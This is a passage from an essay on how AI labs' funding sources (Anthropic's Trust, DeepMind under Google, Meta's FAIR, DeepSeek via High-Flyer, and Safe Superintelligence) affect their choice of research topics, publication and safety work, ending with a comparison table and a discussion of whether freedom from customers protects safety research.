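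It is less clear who could overrule the Trust. Fried said in June that a supermajority of investors could end it, which he considered an advantage because it would discourage trustees from going too far. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no such power in the company's certificate and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not then public. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This would be an important check on bad trustees, but it would also let people who hold a lot of Anthropic stock override the only body designed to have no financial interest in the company.

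Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its four current members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are well qualified to notice a careless board, but may need outside help to judge whether a safety research programme is adequate. Once the founders' special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing the whole board will take longer.

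Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. His complaint is partly about emphasis. He found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought the company treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He also thought Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Anthropic did warn investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and described on the first page its duty to balance their interests against others'. But the emphasis could affect what the company does later. Shareholders who didn't expect it to give up much revenue for safety are more likely to sell when it does, and the fall in the share price would make the next such decision more expensive.

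## Research funded by patrons, parent companies or trading profits

Anthropic's shareholders may sell their shares if the company gives up revenue for safety, but some AI labs have had almost no revenue and have relied on funding from a parent company, a hedge fund or unusually patient investors. If research elsewhere changes because labs need to sell products, labs funded this way should have kept more freedom to choose what they study and publish.

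### DeepMind inside Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders asked for a ban on military uses of their technology and for an ethics board to oversee it. Google never publicly named the board's members, and according to later accounts, the board met only once.

Google's money meant that for years DeepMind hardly had to sell anything to outsiders. In 2019 its revenue was £266 million, nearly all from other parts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and it lost £477 million. Alphabet also wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind reported its first profit, £44 million, in 2020, after its revenue tripled. But the customer was still Alphabet, which could decide what to pay, so the profit is poor evidence that the research had begun to support itself.

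Google got useful technology from DeepMind in return, including more natural computer speech and software that cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40 percent, but much of the research had no obvious product. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and in 2020 AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins with an accuracy biologists had sought for decades. DeepMind released AlphaFold's code in 2021 and put about 200 million predicted structures online for free the next year. Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

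DeepMind's founders didn't want to depend on Google's goodwill, so they spent years negotiating for a legal structure like a nonprofit's. They argued that no single company should control very powerful AI. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks in April, and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. Google had paid for the lab and had little reason to give up control of it. DeepMind couldn't easily leave because it had no other source of money on that scale.

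The failure of the talks had no visible effect on research at first. In April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's success prompted Google's "code red", Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. The combined lab's most important project became Gemini, the family of models that Google now uses across its products. In October 2024 Google also moved the Gemini app team into the lab, so DeepMind, which was founded to study general intelligence, now also builds a consumer product.

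Google had good technical reasons for the merger, since its two labs were building large language models separately and competing for the same chips. It also had a large advertising business to protect from chatbots. No sales goal for the lab is publicly known, so the merger doesn't count as a change driven by a revenue target. It shows that a parent company can redirect a lab for commercial reasons even when the lab has no revenue target.

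DeepMind also became less open with AlphaFold. It published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without the code, and gave scientists limited use of the model through a website. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that Alphabet had set up to discover drugs, had helped develop the model and stood to gain if other drug companies couldn't run it. After scientists protested, DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use. The restrictions on Gemini papers had similar commercial reasons.

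The ban on military uses did not last either. In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, TIME reported. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. But DeepMind kept publishing safety research after the turn to Gemini, including a framework for dangerous capabilities in 2024 and a 145-page paper on the technical safety of AGI in 2025.

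### Meta's FAIR

Facebook, now Meta, set up its research laboratory, FAIR, in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who had helped develop modern neural networks. LeCun wanted to build machines with human-level intelligence. He also insisted on open research, so FAIR published its work and gave away its software, including PyTorch, which much of the field uses to build neural networks. Facebook paid for the lab with advertising revenue. In return, the company gained recruits, prestige and tools that outsiders improved for free, which was enough to justify the lab while it was a small expense.

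Meta became less patient with purely academic research when its investors became less patient with the company. Its share price fell by almost two-thirds in 2022, and it cut about 21,000 jobs over the next several months. The cuts included roughly a dozen scientists who had used a language model to predict the shapes of more than 600 million proteins. Former employees told the Financial Times that Meta was moving away from purely academic projects towards AI that could make money. Meta also created a product group for generative AI in February 2023.

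This is better evidence of commercial influence than the DeepMind merger, because former Meta employees made the connection themselves. However, the pressure was to cut costs, which isn't quite the same as having to meet a sales target. Alphabet and Meta both relied on advertising revenue, but Alphabet kept its protein researchers through the same period while Meta dismissed its own, so the effect of a parent company's funding on research depends a good deal on the parent.

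FAIR built the first Llama language model, released in February 2023, and the product group then took over the series. After Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new organization called Meta Superintelligence Labs. FAIR became part of it. That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in the new organization, including some at FAIR, but spared the team working on its next frontier model.

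LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start a company. He had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works, partly from video. Scientific and commercial disagreements both gave him reason to leave, as they did Jerry Tworek at OpenAI, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

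FAIR published a lot of research in the years when it had the most freedom, but little of it was about controlling systems more capable than people. Customers played no part in that choice, and LeCun thought the danger from such systems was overblown.

### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund High-Flyer earned enough from trading to pay for research on AGI, which Webmind and Sentient could not do. At its peak in 2021 it managed around 100 billion yuan, well over a hundred times as much as Sentient's fund. It bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, largely for its own machine-learning work, before the United States restricted their export to China in October 2022. The chips were just as useful for training language models.

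High-Flyer set up DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023. Liang controlled both, so the fund's clients had no say in how he spent its fees, and DeepSeek had no outside investors to satisfy. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but restrictions on chips were. A trading firm is still a risky patron, because a bad year for the fund can leave less money for research. In December 2021, before DeepSeek existed, High-Flyer apologized to its clients for poor results.

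DeepSeek sold access to its models at low prices and offered its chatbot for free. In March 2025 it disclosed that one day's use would have brought in about $562,000 if everyone had paid full price for its best model, while the chips cost about $87,000 to rent. Its actual income was much lower, and even the theoretical figure comes to only about $205 million a year.

DeepSeek published detailed papers on its methods and let anyone download its main models. The shortage of chips influenced its research agenda more clearly than any customer did. Much of its research was about getting more out of fewer chips, for instance by dividing a model into many specialized parts and using only a few of them for each word.

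DeepSeek published much less on safety, and it was not on METR's 2025 list of companies with published safety frameworks. In September 2025 CAISI, an American government testing centre, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. That gap is too large to dismiss just because CAISI belongs to a government that regards China as a rival.

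Trading profits are no longer DeepSeek's main source of new money. In June 2026 it completed its first outside funding round, worth more than $7 billion, according to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). Liang put in a controlling share himself, and the largest outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports that a second round of 100 to 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion) valued the company at about 615.5 billion yuan.

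A rough calculation shows why High-Flyer could not have paid this bill. Bloomberg reported that its funds gained about 57 percent in 2025 and that it managed more than 70 billion yuan. If it kept a fifth of the profits, a common fee, it earned about 5 billion yuan in an exceptionally good year. DeepSeek's two funding rounds raised about 30 times that amount.

Liang has given up very little formal control. The 31 outside investors in the second round bought into a partnership that holds shares in DeepSeek, and Liang owns 99 percent of the company that manages the partnership. He still holds about 67 percent of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. Tencent and CATL each supplied just under a tenth of the partnership's money, giving each an interest of about 1.7 percent in DeepSeek from this round. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports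 that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that he was still committed to AGI.

Investors can have influence without votes, however. DeepSeek's new investors include phone companies, chipmakers, carmakers and app developers, which could supply DeepSeek or buy from it. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* also lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, whose aims may have little to do with profit or basic science. The valuation also creates an expectation of sales. At the 10 to 15 times yearly revenue used earlier for OpenAI, DeepSeek would need sales of 41 to 62 billion yuan a year, or about $6 billion to $9 billion, to justify it. It is too early to know whether any of this will change what DeepSeek's researchers study.

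### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company's only product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and the founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). In their founding statement, which is still on SSI's website, they argue that going without customers will keep safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They also promise to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so SSI always intended to do more than safety research.

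Investors put $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company that June. Gross left at the end of the month and later joined Meta, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do", he told staff and investors in a message posted on the company's *Updates* (2025).

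In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever explained how a lab with much less money could keep up with its competitors. He said much of their spending went on serving users, some of their researchers worked on product features, and the rest of their compute was split among many projects. He also argued that testing a new idea rarely needs the largest computer. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, for example, used more than 64 chips.

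Patel objected that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. If SSI had spread its $3 billion over three years, it would have had $1 billion a year, at most a fifth of OpenAI's spending. But SSI could spend all of that on one idea and give it far more than OpenAI would, particularly if the complaints about compute credits at OpenAI are accurate. Sutskever's argument is therefore strong for the early stages of research, though he conceded that more compute helps a lab that wants to build the best system.

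SSI reached that stage in July 2026, when Nvidia made an investment that would help SSI increase its compute tenfold. The companies didn't disclose the sum, which press reports put at about $5 billion. SSI said its research was now "worth scaling" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The cost of compute had led OpenAI to its first product, but SSI, which had sold nothing, got funding from a supplier instead.

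In return, Nvidia got to see research that SSI shows to almost nobody. NVIDIA (2026) said it invested after "rare access" to this work and that SSI's insights would help it improve its chips. SSI had previously relied mainly on chips from Google, whose parent company is also an investor, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). So SSI has no customers to please, but it does have two big suppliers with AI businesses of their own.

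SSI's investors may not wait indefinitely either. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some were believed to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, but it did not attribute this claim to any named investor. One investor, Gavin Baker, said publicly that a model was about to appear, but none had by 25 November. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) counts about 50 employees, about $8 billion raised, and no model, product or paper in more than two years. It estimates a 40 percent chance that SSI will have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

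SSI's money may not last long. If it had been spending $300 million a year on compute, ten times as much compute would cost up to $3 billion a year. At that rate, even the full $8 billion would run out in under three years. Sutskever told Patel that SSI would work out how to make money later. He answered "Maybe" when Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence without releasing anything first.

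### How the labs compare

| Lab | Choice of topics | Publication | Safety work | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2014 to 2022 | Wide, at Google's expense | Extensive | Published | Secure while Google paid |
| Google DeepMind since 2023 | Gemini first, alongside natural science | Extensive, with commercial limits | Published | Secure, but not independent |
| FAIR | Wide until about 2022, then narrower | Extensive | Little on controlling advanced AI | Smaller, inside a product-led group |
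| DeepSeek | Wide, but short of chips | Detailed papers and free models | Little published | Now relies on outside investors too |
| SSI | Apparently complete | None | None published | Depends on investors' patience |

The clearest advantage of these arrangements is the freedom to choose research topics. Google paid for AlphaFold long before it could have earned anything, and SSI has apparently spent two years on a single research direction. According to Globes, outside experts think SSI is working on models that keep learning after their training ends. If they are right, SSI is pursuing much the same question that Tworek left OpenAI to study. But this freedom belongs to whoever controls the money. A founder still controls it at DeepSeek and at SSI, while DeepMind and FAIR lost much of their freedom when their parent companies changed priorities.

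It is hard to know how far to trust the comparison, because it rests on a handful of labs whose founders chose how to fund them. A founder who dislikes product deadlines will look for investors who don't impose any, so the funding may be a result of the research agenda as much as its cause. Few other scientists could have raised $1 billion on their reputation, as Sutskever did with a staff of about ten, or funded research from a hedge fund they owned. Timing also matters, because DeepMind and FAIR had the most freedom before leading research needed billions of dollars' worth of chips.

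DeepMind and FAIR each kept the same funder throughout, so the changes within them are more informative than the differences between labs. Advertising paid for both before and after 2022, yet both turned towards products within months of ChatGPT's release. Competition and the parent companies' wish to protect their existing revenue can together explain that change, which the source of the money can't explain by itself.

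### Does freedom from customers protect safety research?

SSI's claim to insulate safety from commercial pressure may be true, but nobody outside the company and its backers can check it. If its researchers have made important progress on alignment, no other lab can use the results or look for mistakes in them. Sutskever told Patel that he had ideas about how machines could learn as reliably as people do, but that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail". A lab without customers still has a motive for secrecy if it hopes to build the most powerful system first.

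DeepSeek did the opposite, sharing its models and methods but very little safety research. Openness about capabilities and work on safety are separate choices, and a lab without sales pressure can neglect either. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have customers and deadlines, have published far more about safety than DeepSeek and SSI combined.

A weaker version of the claim holds up better, that freedom from customers can give safety researchers time if the people in charge want the research done. When Christiano, Leike and colleagues published their work on human preferences in 2017, OpenAI sold nothing and Google funded DeepMind. They didn't have to justify the work by a launch date or a sales forecast. LeCun's FAIR also had time, but used it mostly for research other than safety.

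Going without users also has a drawback for safety. Patel pointed out that aircraft and computer software became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever partly agreed, saying he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because even people who work on it struggle to imagine what powerful systems will be like. He expected any superintelligence to reach the public in stages, including a period of learning on the job. SSI has not announced any arrangement for outside testing of its models.

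The law currently does little to fill that gap. California and New York require safety frameworks only from developers with large revenues, so SSI could train a model as dangerous as any on the market without having to publish a framework.
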